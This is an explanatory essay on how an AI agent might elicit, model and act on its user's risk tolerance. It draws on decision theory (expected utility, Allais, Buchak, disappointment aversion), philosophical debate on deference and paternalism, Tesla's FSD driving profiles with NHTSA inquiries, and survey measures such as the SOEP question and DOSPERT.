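# How an AI Agent Should Learn and Adopt Its User's Risk Tolerance

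## What risk tolerance is and what delegating a risky decision involves

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a person is willing to take. Decision theorists call it a risk attitude, meaning how a person trades a better average outcome against a wider spread of outcomes or a worse worst case. It matters whenever one party, the agent, decides for another, the principal. In financial advice the principal is a client, and with an AI product the principal is a user. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or moving money with little supervision, make decisions of this kind, and each one involves some level of risk whether or not anybody thought about it.

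*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses two diners to illustrate the problem. Nate and Kate both prefer Restaurant A, a popular new place that takes no reservations, to Restaurant B, a mediocre one that does. Both value dinner at A more than twice as highly as dinner at B, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at A. Nate goes to A anyway, while Kate books B. In another example, Pat and Matt equally dislike waiting in airports and missing flights, yet Pat arrives three hours before departure and Matt one hour before. An assistant with each person's rankings and perfect data on table availability and airport queues would still not know what to book.

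### Expected utility and the cost of a wrong number

The standard tool for analysing such choices is expected utility. A utility u(x) is a number for how much a person values outcome x. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest total. When the outcomes are sums of money, the shape of u describes the person's attitude to risk. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds, so the person turns down fair bets. In *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018) explain that economists usually attribute risk aversion to this diminishing value of wealth, but urge them to take other accounts seriously too.

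To put a number on the shape, economists often use the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, one of several that Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, review:

u(y) = y^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ) for ρ ≠ 1, and u(y) = ln y for ρ = 1

Here y is the person's final wealth and ρ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At ρ = 0 the person is risk neutral and cares only about average final wealth. Higher values mean more caution. "Relative" means that the stakes are measured as proportions of wealth, so someone who refuses to bet a fifth of her wealth at given odds and proportional payoffs will refuse to do so however rich or poor she is.

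Take a user with $100,000 who may accept an even chance of ending up with $80,000 or $130,000. On average the gamble leaves $105,000. What it is worth to this user is its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the user finds exactly as good as the gamble. With ρ = 1, the average of ln 80,000 and ln 130,000 is about 11.53, and the sum of money with that logarithm is about $101,980. That is better than the $100,000 in hand, so the user accepts. The gap between the average and the certainty equivalent, here about $3,020, is the risk premium: what the user would give up on average to be rid of the uncertainty. The same steps for other values of ρ give:

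| ρ | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $105,000 | $0 | accept |
| 1 | $101,980 | $3,020 | accept |
| 2 | $99,048 | $5,952 | decline |
| 3 | $96,354 | $8,646 | decline |

The gamble is worth accepting only for a user whose ρ is below about 1.67, so an agent that has every fact about the gamble right can still choose wrongly if it misjudges ρ. Suppose it assumes ρ = 1 for a user whose ρ is really 3. It accepts the gamble, which for that user is as bad as losing $3,646. The opposite mistake, declining the gamble for a user whose ρ is 1, costs that user the equivalent of $1,980.

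The formula also requires the user's wealth. A user with $1,000,000 and ρ = 3, facing the same possible loss of $20,000 or gain of $30,000, has a certainty equivalent of about $1,004,070, which is more than the user's current wealth, so the user should accept. Barseghyan and colleagues call this requirement a major drawback because researchers often cannot observe wealth. An agent with access to only one brokerage account has much the same problem.

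### Beliefs, capacity and ambiguity

Now suppose the agent only sees the user decline the gamble. The user could have a ρ of 3, or could be pessimistic about the odds. A user with ρ = 1 who thinks the good outcome has only a 40% chance values the gamble at about $97,150 and also declines. These explanations call for different responses, because the agent can give better odds to a user who is wrong about them, and the user may then decide differently, whereas a user who simply dislikes the risk has made no error to fix.

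It takes a well-chosen pair of choices to separate a person's beliefs from their risk attitude. Barseghyan and colleagues work with households that face a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Say one will pay $1,000 for full insurance, twice the expected loss. If it is risk neutral but believes the chance of loss is 10%, it will pay $500, exactly half as much, for a policy that covers half the loss. If it knows the true odds and is risk averse, it will pay more than $500 (about $650 on one common utility curve), because the first $5,000 of cover removes the most painful part of the loss.

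Risk capacity is the size of loss a person can afford, whatever their willingness to bear it. CFA Institute's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, a paper from the professional body for investment managers, separates how much risk investors are willing to take from how much they are able to take. If the user in the example must produce $90,000 next month to complete a house purchase, the $80,000 outcome may rule out the gamble even if their ρ is close to zero. The smooth formula above does not account for the $90,000 threshold, so an agent that relies on ρ alone will miss it. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling*, a guide for advisers, adds a third factor, the amount of risk that the client's goals require. It instructs advisers to assess need, ability and emotional tolerance for losses independently and then reconcile them, so an agent that asks only how much risk the user would like still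 has to assess need and ability.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds. A user may accept a gamble on a coin toss but refuse the same payoffs when nobody can say how likely each one is. More research into the odds may satisfy that user, but it won't help Kate, who already knows that her chance of getting a table is one in two. Clatterbuck and colleagues also distinguish people who ignore very unlikely outcomes altogether, which can be mistaken for caution when the unlikely outcome is a jackpot and for recklessness when it is a disaster.

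### Why one number may not describe a person

Kate's choice is harder to explain with expected utility than it looks. Suppose dinner at A is worth 10 to her, dinner at B 4, and no dinner 0. Trying for A then has an expected utility of 5, which is more than 4, so on these values she should try for it, as Nate does. One reply is that her choice proves the values wrong, because she finds uncertainty stressful and the stress makes an evening spent queueing worth less to her. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue against this reply with a third diner, Tate, who does not mind risk but dislikes the food at A. Kate and Tate both book B, and an agent that stores a single score for "try Restaurant A" might hold the same score for both. But if A offers a guaranteed table, only Kate will want it.

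The best-known difficulty comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 set out two pairs of options. In their usual dollar version they are:

| Option | Chances |
|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain |
| B | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| C | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| D | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. If the utility of receiving nothing is zero, choosing A over B means that u($1 million) > 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.10 × u($5 million), which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million). Choosing D over C means the reverse. No utility curve allows both choices, so no value of ρ does.

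The pattern is less common than Clatterbuck and colleagues claim when they write that most people show it. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern a "fragile empirical finding". In one well-known experiment with hypothetical millions, 44% of 236 people chose A and D, 7% made the opposite pair of choices, and the rest chose consistently with expected utility. In a representative Dutch sample, Huck and Müller (2012), whose data Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed, found the pattern in 34% of people when the stakes were imaginary millions and in 19% when they were real sums of up to about $28. Across all the pooled experiments with real money, the opposite pair of choices was slightly more common than the pattern. An agent therefore should not assume that a given user shows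 the pattern, but it cannot rule it out either, especially when the stakes are large.

Even so, using a single number has a separate problem with small stakes. Barseghyan and colleagues recount the economist Matthew Rabin's argument about a person who, at any level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $10.10. If one utility curve governs all her choices, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. A possible answer is that people solve lifelong financial problems, so the curve that fits one decision need not fit another. Either way, a ρ that an agent works out from a user's small purchases may be absurd when applied to the user's retirement savings.

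Two alternatives deal with these difficulties by adding something to the curve. The philosopher Lara Buchak's is risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least, and adds each improvement on it. The weight of an improvement depends on the chance of getting it, but need not equal that chance:

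REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The outcomes run from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), Pᵢ is the chance of doing at least as well as xᵢ, and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A convex function such as r(p) = p² gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability, so it describes someone who avoids risk. If Kate has that function, Restaurant A is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, which is below 4, even though she likes the food just as much as before.

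Buchak gives the example of choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, 50% of 4, 29% of 6 and 1% of 7. The start-up's expected utility is slightly higher, at 4.01. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value falls to 3.10, and with r(p) = √p, which suits a person inclined to risk, it rises to 4.88. The squared function also fits the Allais choices, provided $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to the person as $1 million.

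Disappointment aversion, the other alternative, gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what the person expected. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, showed that one extra number, β, is enough to allow for the Allais choices. Ending up with nothing is a bitter result when a million was nearly certain, and much less so when nothing was the likely result all along. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, restate Gul's rule as a balance:

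expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment

The value of a gamble is the level of utility at which this equation holds. Elation is the amount by which an outcome exceeds that level, and disappointment is the amount by which it falls short. If β = 0, the rule reduces to expected utility.

For a gamble at even odds, the rule puts a weight of 1/(2 + β) on the better outcome and the rest on the worse one. With β = 0.5, the weights are 40% and 60%. A user with ρ = 1 and β = 0.5 therefore values the gamble over $80,000 and $130,000 at about $97,150, the same figure as for the pessimist, and declines it for a third reason. Disappointment aversion also explains Rabin's small bets. A person with β = 0.12 wants to win about $11.20 for every $10 at risk, so she refuses a bet that would win her only $10.10. This doesn't require an absurd utility curve, so she can still be reasonable about bets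 of $1,000. If the theory is right for a given user, small gambles mostly reveal β, and only large ones reveal ρ.

Those values are roughly typical of ordinary people. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) estimated a median β of 0.121 and a median ρ of 0.451 from choices in an earlier laboratory experiment. A user with these median values would accept the gamble, at a certainty equivalent of about $102,200. But people vary around the median, and because β governs how strongly a person reacts to the downside, Kim and colleagues argue that an AI adviser on insurance or investments has to learn both β and ρ.

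### Which preferences count, and three steps for using them

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preferences, whereas the discussion so far assumes that the user has only one set to find. Stated preferences are what a person says they want in a questionnaire, an instruction or an interview. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from the person's choices. Deep preferences are those that would best satisfy the person's underlying values and commitments.

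A user's stated attitude to risk can easily differ from the one her actions show. An investor might tell an agent that she is saving for thirty years and can sit through a market fall, while her account shows that she sold everything in the last one. An agent that learned from the account would sell at the bottom again. CFA Institute says advice should serve an investor's stable, reasoned willingness to take risk. It warns that the attitudes shown in her actions are often passing reactions to circumstances, and that a portfolio built on them will usually carry less risk than she wants in the long run. This guidance is sound if she sold in a moment of panic, but less so if her calm answer was bravado and the sale was the first real evidence of what she could stand. Neither her answer nor her account settles which it was, and Clatterbuck and colleagues set deep preferences aside because they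 are the hardest to elicit.

Whichever preferences it aims at, an agent has to take three steps, which condense a six-part scheme in their paper.

1. Elicit. The designer picks the kind of preference to aim at and a form in which to record it, such as an answer to a question, a row in a price list or a trade in an account, and the agent collects the data.
2. Model. The agent turns the data into something that predicts choices it has not yet seen. This may be a value of ρ, a pair of values for ρ and β, a broad category such as "cautious", or a machine-learning model with no theory of risk behind it. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that any existing theory can serve as ground truth, since the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.
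3. Act. The agent uses the prediction to decide, either as a proxy that copies its user's attitude or as a tool whose attitude the developer has largely fixed.

Their suggested simple starting point goes through all three. The user rates their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the system sorts the answer into one of five classes, each with an assigned behaviour. For international flights, the most cautious users arrive six hours early, average users three, and the boldest users one. The scheme is easy to build and explain, but it leaves out how much the user minds waiting. Two people who both answer 5 arrive three hours early, even if one enjoys the lounge and the other has small children.

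How precise the model has to be depends on the decision. For the gamble over $80,000 and $130,000, if ρ describes the user well, the agent only has to know whether the user's ρ is above or below 1.67. An estimate of 3, give or take 1, is precise enough for the agent to decline. If the estimate is 1.5, give or take 0.5, the agent can't tell whether to accept or decline, so it has a reason to ask the user before it commits the money.

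## Philosophical arguments about whose risk attitude should govern

An agent that knew its user's ρ exactly would still need a reason to act on it. A doctor who chooses for an unconscious patient could go by the patient's attitude to risk, by the doctor's own, or by a rule that applies to every patient. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), separates three views:

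- Permissive: the decision-maker may use any rational attitude to risk, including their own.
- Required: the decision-maker must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, whatever the principal's attitude is.
- Deferential: the decision-maker must use the principal's attitude, or a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

Thoma's example is a choice between two treatments for a life-threatening condition. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A patient who values every year equally may still prefer the certain loss. If so, the doctor must choose the certain loss on the deferential view and may choose either treatment on the permissive view. On a required view that demands risk neutrality, the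 doctor must choose the gamble. Health economists apply this kind of risk neutrality when they rank treatments by expected quality-adjusted life-years, a method that doesn't account for patients' attitudes to risk.

Philosophers' intuitions about such cases conflict. Buchak thinks we clearly must defer to a person's risk attitude when we know it. Luc Bovens, whose work Thoma discusses, finds it reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, because whoever chooses has to live with being responsible for a disaster. Thoma replies that if responsibility gives the decision-maker a say, it is hard to see why it should justify only extra caution. Bovens's argument is also hard to apply to an AI agent, which may have nothing to lose from a disaster. Its developer does have something to lose, and Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers' own attitudes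 deserve some weight because developers share responsibility for what their agents do.

### Ends or means

Suppose a cautious client learns that her adviser put her retirement savings into a bet that could have wiped them out. The bet paid off and left her with slightly more money than a safer investment would have. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether she has lost anything she values. If she is cautious only as a way of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she also values not being exposed to such risks, the adviser deprived her of that regardless of how the bet turned out.

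Buchak treats risk attitudes as strategies. Two people can want the same things equally and differ only in how they pursue them. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley hold instead that people care about chances themselves, so a patient may dislike a 10% chance of losing eighteen years even if the loss never comes.

Thoma argues that the disagreement affects both of the usual defences of deference, which are that it is good for people to get what they value and that overriding them fails to respect their autonomy. Both defences cover risk attitudes if people value safety or excitement for its own sake. If a risk attitude is only a means to a person's ends, the first defence fails, because a decision-maker who pursues those ends in another reasonable way is still pursuing her good. The second then depends on how much the attitude matters to her. Thoma compares it with a shopper's habit of always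 taking the left of two identical lettuces, which others can ignore without wronging her. A risk attitude may be closer to a character trait than to that habit, but a cautious person might still be glad to have a bolder representative.

The adviser example makes the means-only position look worse than it is, because the adviser both departs from the client's attitude and takes a risk that hardly any reasonable person would take with a pension. Someone who regards risk attitudes as means can still condemn the recklessness. A cleaner test is an adviser who puts 60% of the client's money in stocks, when she would have picked 30%, shortly before the market rises. She has a strong complaint if she asked for 30%, and a weaker one if she only asked for a comfortable retirement. An agent can find out which kind of request its user is making without settling what risk attitudes are in general.

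### Proxies, tools and the designs between them

Clatterbuck and colleagues use this disagreement to build two models of an AI agent. A proxy represents its user, so it acts as the user would and copies their attitude to risk. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is a natural example, since other people will take its choices for the user's own. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developer either fixes the risk setting or offers a few to choose from, like the conservative, moderate and aggressive funds in a workplace pension.

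Users can predict what a proxy will do if they know themselves well and it copies their risk attitude accurately, but a proxy fitted to one person has no track record comparable to a tool's. Many people run the same version of a tool, so users can look at how it has behaved for others. For example, the developer of a travel assistant could publish the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports at each setting.

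Most products will fall somewhere between the two models, and Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven designs, in order of increasing control by the developer:

| Design | Where the agent's attitude to risk comes from |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | A prediction of what this user would do in each situation |
| Deference with guardrails | The user's attitude, unless the developer has ruled it out as unreasonable |
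| Partly calibrated default | The developer's starting point, such as risk neutrality, moved part of the way towards the user |
| Demographic calibration | The attitude common among people like the user |
| Menu | The user's pick from several fixed settings |
| Fixed by domain | The developer's setting for each context, for example more caution with large sums |
| Single fixed profile | One setting for every user and every context |

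More developer control can improve the fit between agent and user. A user who picks "cautious" from a developer's menu will often get an agent closer to her own attitude than one that guesses from her age and sex. The guess can also be unfair. Women are on average more risk averse than men in some of the studies that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, but an agent that invests timidly for a bold woman because of that average serves her badly. Pure deference works only if the agent can learn the user's attitude accurately, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think the usual lottery questions are too unreliable for that.

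### When the user's attitude is unknown

An agent needs a default risk attitude for new users, whose own attitudes it doesn't yet know. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes a Risk Principle for choosing on someone else's behalf. It says to choose as if the person had the most risk-averse attitude within reason, unless you know that their attitude is different, in which case you should use theirs. Her example is an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would help a pulled muscle a little. The acquaintance could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should use heat, because avoiding it would be more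 cautious than is reasonable.

Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose taste you don't know, where learning that most people prefer chocolate is a good reason to buy it. She thinks that learning most people would risk the heat is not a good reason to apply it if a sizeable minority would refuse. A developer who follows her view would therefore set the default near the cautious end of the reasonable range rather than at the average user's attitude.

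Clatterbuck and colleagues write that Buchak gives no justification for favouring caution, but Buchak's 2017 paper contains one. Buchak thinks that someone who chooses for another person owes them an explanation whenever a different choice would have turned out better, and that a worse result calls for a stronger explanation. "It might have been a pulled muscle" is a fair explanation to give someone whose moderate pain continues, but "It might have been a spasm" is a poor one to give someone in intense pain. Clatterbuck and colleagues' main objection still stands, because a missed gain is also a loss, and treating it as the lesser loss is already risk averse.

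Over a working life, missed gains can be large. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. It grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio with 30% in stocks, $676,126 in a moderate one with 60%, and $892,028 in an aggressive one with 80%. The largest losses along the way were 14.0%, 32.3% and 44.4%. (The annual returns given alongside, 8.1%, 9.4% and 10.0%, would need about 47 years to produce these totals, so the dates are probably slightly off.)

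Those totals favour the aggressive portfolio with hindsight. To test the Risk Principle, we need to know what each portfolio is worth in advance to users with different attitudes. Suppose a user puts $10,000, her only savings, into one of them for 40 years. Returns vary as much as they did in Schwab's figures, independently from year to year, and the logarithm of yearly growth follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. The constant-relative-risk-aversion formula then gives:

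certainty equivalent = $10,000 × e^(40[m − (ρ − 1)s²/2])

| User's ρ | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $225,000 | $364,000 | $453,000 |
| 3 | $170,000 | $165,000 | $121,000 |
| 5 | $129,000 | $75,000 | $32,000 |

Under a conservative default, the user with ρ = 1 loses half of what the aggressive portfolio was worth to her. Under an aggressive default, the user with ρ = 3 loses only 29%, but the user with ρ = 5 loses about 75%. Whether caution is the safer mistake therefore depends on how cautious a reasonable person can be, and Buchak accepts that we may be unable to say exactly where that limit lies.

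The Risk Principle applies only until the agent learns the user's attitude to risk, so the user loses little if the agent asks early. One year in the conservative portfolio costs the user with ρ = 1 about 1.7% of her savings, but the loss becomes very large if the agent never asks.

Caution is also the wrong starting point for some people. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even when its expected value is lower, and that this is easier to justify when the person has only bad options. If someone has $5,000 and needs $20,000 for an operation, keeping the $5,000 safe does her little good. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that the theory of fair distribution Buchak derives from her principle can, when applied to uncertain prospects, recommend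 choices against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals. A developer who sets one very cautious default for millions of users could also go against their unanimous preferences, if all of them are bolder than the default.

### One bet or a hundred

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused to bet on a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, yet offered to take a hundred such bets. Each bet gains $50 on average. A hundred independent bets lose money overall only if the bettor wins 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.0004.

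Now suppose a hundred users each face the bet once, through agents from the same developer. The developer can be almost certain that the users will gain as a group if every agent accepts. But each user still has an even chance of losing $100, and the group's gain does not help the fifty or so who lose, because the winners do not pay them back. This conflict between the developer's and the user's viewpoints is an instance of what Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), calls the moral proxy problem. An AI agent might act for a "low-level" agent, such as the user who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator who settles many decisions at once.

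In Thoma's own example, a rescue centre can send its team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator who faces this choice once in a career may well take the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A designer whose software will face it a hundred times can expect to save 150 people by gambling each time and 100 by always taking the certain rescue. The chance that the gambles save fewer than 100 is again about 0.0004. From the designer's viewpoint the software should be risk neutral, and Thoma points out that the standard method of building agents, which maximises the expected value of an objective, already produces this result.

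The argument requires the gamble's expected value to exceed the safe option's by a good margin. Thoma notes that a risk-neutral centre would still gamble if the chance of saving three were only 34%. Over a hundred such gambles, the chance of saving fewer than one person per gamble is about 46%, and it takes roughly 27,000 gambles to reduce that chance to 1%.

The argument also requires the bets to be independent, which Thoma assumes. If the hundred users' agents all bet on the same toss, the group either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, with even odds. Agents that put their users' savings into the same stock market are much closer to this case than to a hundred separate tosses, so their developer cannot justify risk neutrality by pointing to the number of users.

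Thoma does not decide whether agents should act for their users or for designers and regulators. If they act for users, designers will knowingly build systems that almost certainly do worse in the aggregate. If they act for designers or regulators, companies and governments take over decisions that individuals used to make, and users have to live with choices they would have rejected. For the $200 bet, the user's viewpoint seems right, since she bears her own loss and has no share in anyone else's gain. That would change if the hundred users agreed to split the results. Each would then receive $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150, and even a very cautious user could accept the bet.

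### Grounds for overriding the user

Someone who favours deference can still limit it, because some attitudes to risk are consistent but unreasonable. Buchak describes someone who always stays at home because she thinks the risk of a car accident is too great. She violates no rule of rational choice, but she gives too much weight to the worst case. At the other extreme, Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They expect the limits of reasonableness to vary with the stakes and the domain. Buchak leaves open whether we should defer to an attitude once we know it is unreasonable.

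As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, a human adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into crypto but can refuse to help, which is milder than overriding him. The law also requires advisers to recommend only suitable investments. An AI agent that declines the trade and explains why, rather than quietly buying bonds instead, leaves the decision with the user, who can still place the trade herself.

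A user's short-term wishes can also conflict with her long-term ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investor who rewards her agent for making only safe bets and ends up with far lower long-run returns than she wanted. They suggest that a person who is cautious about the long run may do better by tolerating more risk in the short run. This is true of only some users. The user with ρ = 3 in the table above does slightly better with the conservative portfolio even over 40 years, so a long horizon alone does not prove that her caution is a mistake. Samuelson's colleague does have conflicting wishes, because he refuses each bet but wants the series, and an agent that offers him one bet at a time will never give him what he wants.

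The agent can tell these users apart by showing them the likely totals for the whole series and asking again, but the totals have to be right. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 has an average of $250. The correct average is $125, and a hundred tosses still lose money about 7% of the time.

Critics call such overrides paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with a person's choices without her consent and for her own supposed good. This objection is strong when a developer caps the risk that a user may take with her own savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that autonomy is a reason against interference that can be outweighed in extreme cases. A user who picks from a menu after seeing the track records has also partly agreed to its limits, though this consent means little if a few companies supply most agents and all set similar limits.

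Thoma argues, in discussing fixed ethics settings in self-driving cars, that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully theirs. This defends speed limits against the charge of paternalism, since how fast to drive past a school was never for the driver alone to decide, but it doesn't defend a developer who caps risk in a savings account, since the savings are the user's.

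### Driving profiles and harm to third parties

An agent that follows its user's risk attitude can endanger other people, even when the user is cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very averse to being late, and whose car calculates that driving 30 mph over the limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. Speeding would fit her aversion to lateness but put pedestrians at risk.

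In Thoma's driving case, the driver has no selfish motive. A car can stay in its lane and have a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes and have a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such choices, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing would kill 200. The case for the regulator's viewpoint is much stronger here than with the $200 bet, because the people who may die have not chosen the driver's attitude to risk and gain nothing from it.

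Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), offers drivers a menu of this sort. Tesla removed the driver's top-speed setting with version 14 in 2025, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026). Drivers now choose among five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which control the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Tesla describes Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, as quoted in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

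In October 2025 some drivers reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information. It added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). That statement left open whether a manufacturer may offer such a setting at all.

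NHTSA had opened a much larger investigation earlier that month, covering about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Electrek (2026) reported 80 violations by December. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), describes an assessment of whether the system detects and responds properly to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. This mainly tests competence, and a car can fail on any profile. Tesla obtained several extensions for its response to the request. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records the latest, granted on 20 March 2026.

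In October 2026, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency was reviewing a petition about a fleet of roughly 1,000 cars. The petition does not concern the Mad Max profile, but it involves users whom NHTSA's 2025 answer cannot make responsible for the speed, because a taxi passenger is not behind the wheel.

For private cars, Tesla decides what each profile does and the driver pays the fines. Owners told 凤凰网 that the profiles change with software updates, that Standard can be too fast, and that Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called a user-set top speed an "anti pattern" and said the company is working to fit the system to drivers' personal preferences. Thoma finds it unfair to hold users responsible for choices when they had no control over how those choices were designed.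 This objection applies to a driver who wants to keep to the speed limit but cannot set a top speed.

Deference with guardrails suits drivers and people outside the car better than giving drivers back the top-speed setting. The driver picks the style, but no profile may exceed a ceiling that the driver cannot raise. Giving back the setting would answer drivers' complaint but would not protect people outside the car, since some drivers would set it too high. The ceiling is hard to set because, as Clatterbuck and colleagues note, traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, and driving much more slowly than the surrounding cars is itself dangerous. The regulator should decide how much leeway this justifies, because it answers to the people outside the car as well as to the driver.

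## Questionnaires and self-reports

The quickest way for an agent to learn how much risk its user wants to take is to ask. Survey researchers and financial advisers have done this for decades, using questionnaires of one to several dozen questions. An agent could give a new user any of these in a few minutes.

The answers are useful only if the questionnaire is reliable and valid. A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results, so it ranks people in much the same order a month later if they haven't changed. A valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire can be reliable but not valid if it consistently measures the wrong thing. Researchers test reliability by asking the same people twice, or by checking how well a questionnaire's items agree with one another. They test validity by comparing the answers with other measures of the same thing and with what people actually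 do. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives rough benchmarks of 0.8 for the correlation between answers a week or two apart and 0.5 for the correlation between two measures of the same thing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

### One general question

The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asks people whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them. They tick a number from 0 ("not at all willing to take risks") to 10 ("very willing to take risks"). In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed the 2004 survey of 22,019 people. The average answer was 4.4, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the most common answer was 5.

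Economists had doubted that the answers meant much, because the question mentions no stakes or odds. Dohmen and colleagues therefore sent interviewers to the homes of another representative sample of 450 adults. The interviewers asked the general question and, more than 20 minutes later, offered choices over real money. In each of 20 rows, people chose between the same gamble, an even chance of €300 or nothing, and a sure amount that rose from €0 to €190. One person in seven was paid the result of one randomly chosen row. The sure amount at which someone switches away from the gamble is roughly their certainty equivalent, and for 78% of people it was below €150, the gamble's average payoff.

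People who described themselves as more willing to take risks stayed with the gamble for longer, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, income and many other factors. But each extra point on the scale went with a switching amount only about €6 higher, while people who gave the same answer typically differed from one another by about €65. On these figures, the general question accounts for only about 5% of the variation in what people chose. It is good enough for comparing large groups, but an agent can learn little from it about how one user would treat one gamble.

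The survey also asked about willingness to take risks in five particular areas, on the same scale. Dohmen and colleagues compared all the answers with people's reported behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points more common each behaviour was among people whose answer was one standard deviation higher:

| Behaviour | Share of sample | General question | Question about that area |
|---|---|---|---|
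| Household owns shares | 34% | +2.9 | +11.7 (financial matters) |
| Plays sport actively | 66% | +6.1 | +14.3 (sports and leisure) |
| Self-employed | 8% | +2.4 | +3.6 (career) |
| Smokes | 29% | +3.7 | +6.0 (health) |

The general question predicted all four behaviours, and Dohmen and colleagues judge it the best all-round predictor. But a question about a specific area better predicted behaviour in that area, and for owning shares it did four times as well. An investment agent that can ask only one question should therefore ask about financial risk. Some of that advantage may be circular, since a person who already owns shares has a reason to call herself willing to take financial risks.

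Answers to the six questions correlated with one another at around 0.5, and a single common factor explained about 60% of their variation. Dohmen and colleagues take this as a sign of one underlying trait. But the six questions share their wording and scale, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers would also raise both figures.

### DOSPERT

The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale measures how likely people are to take particular risks. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, shortened it to 30 items, six for each of five areas: ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational, and social. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each thing, such as "Investing 10% of your annual income in a new business venture" or "Taking a weekend sky-diving class". The six ratings for an area add up to a score between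 6 and 42.

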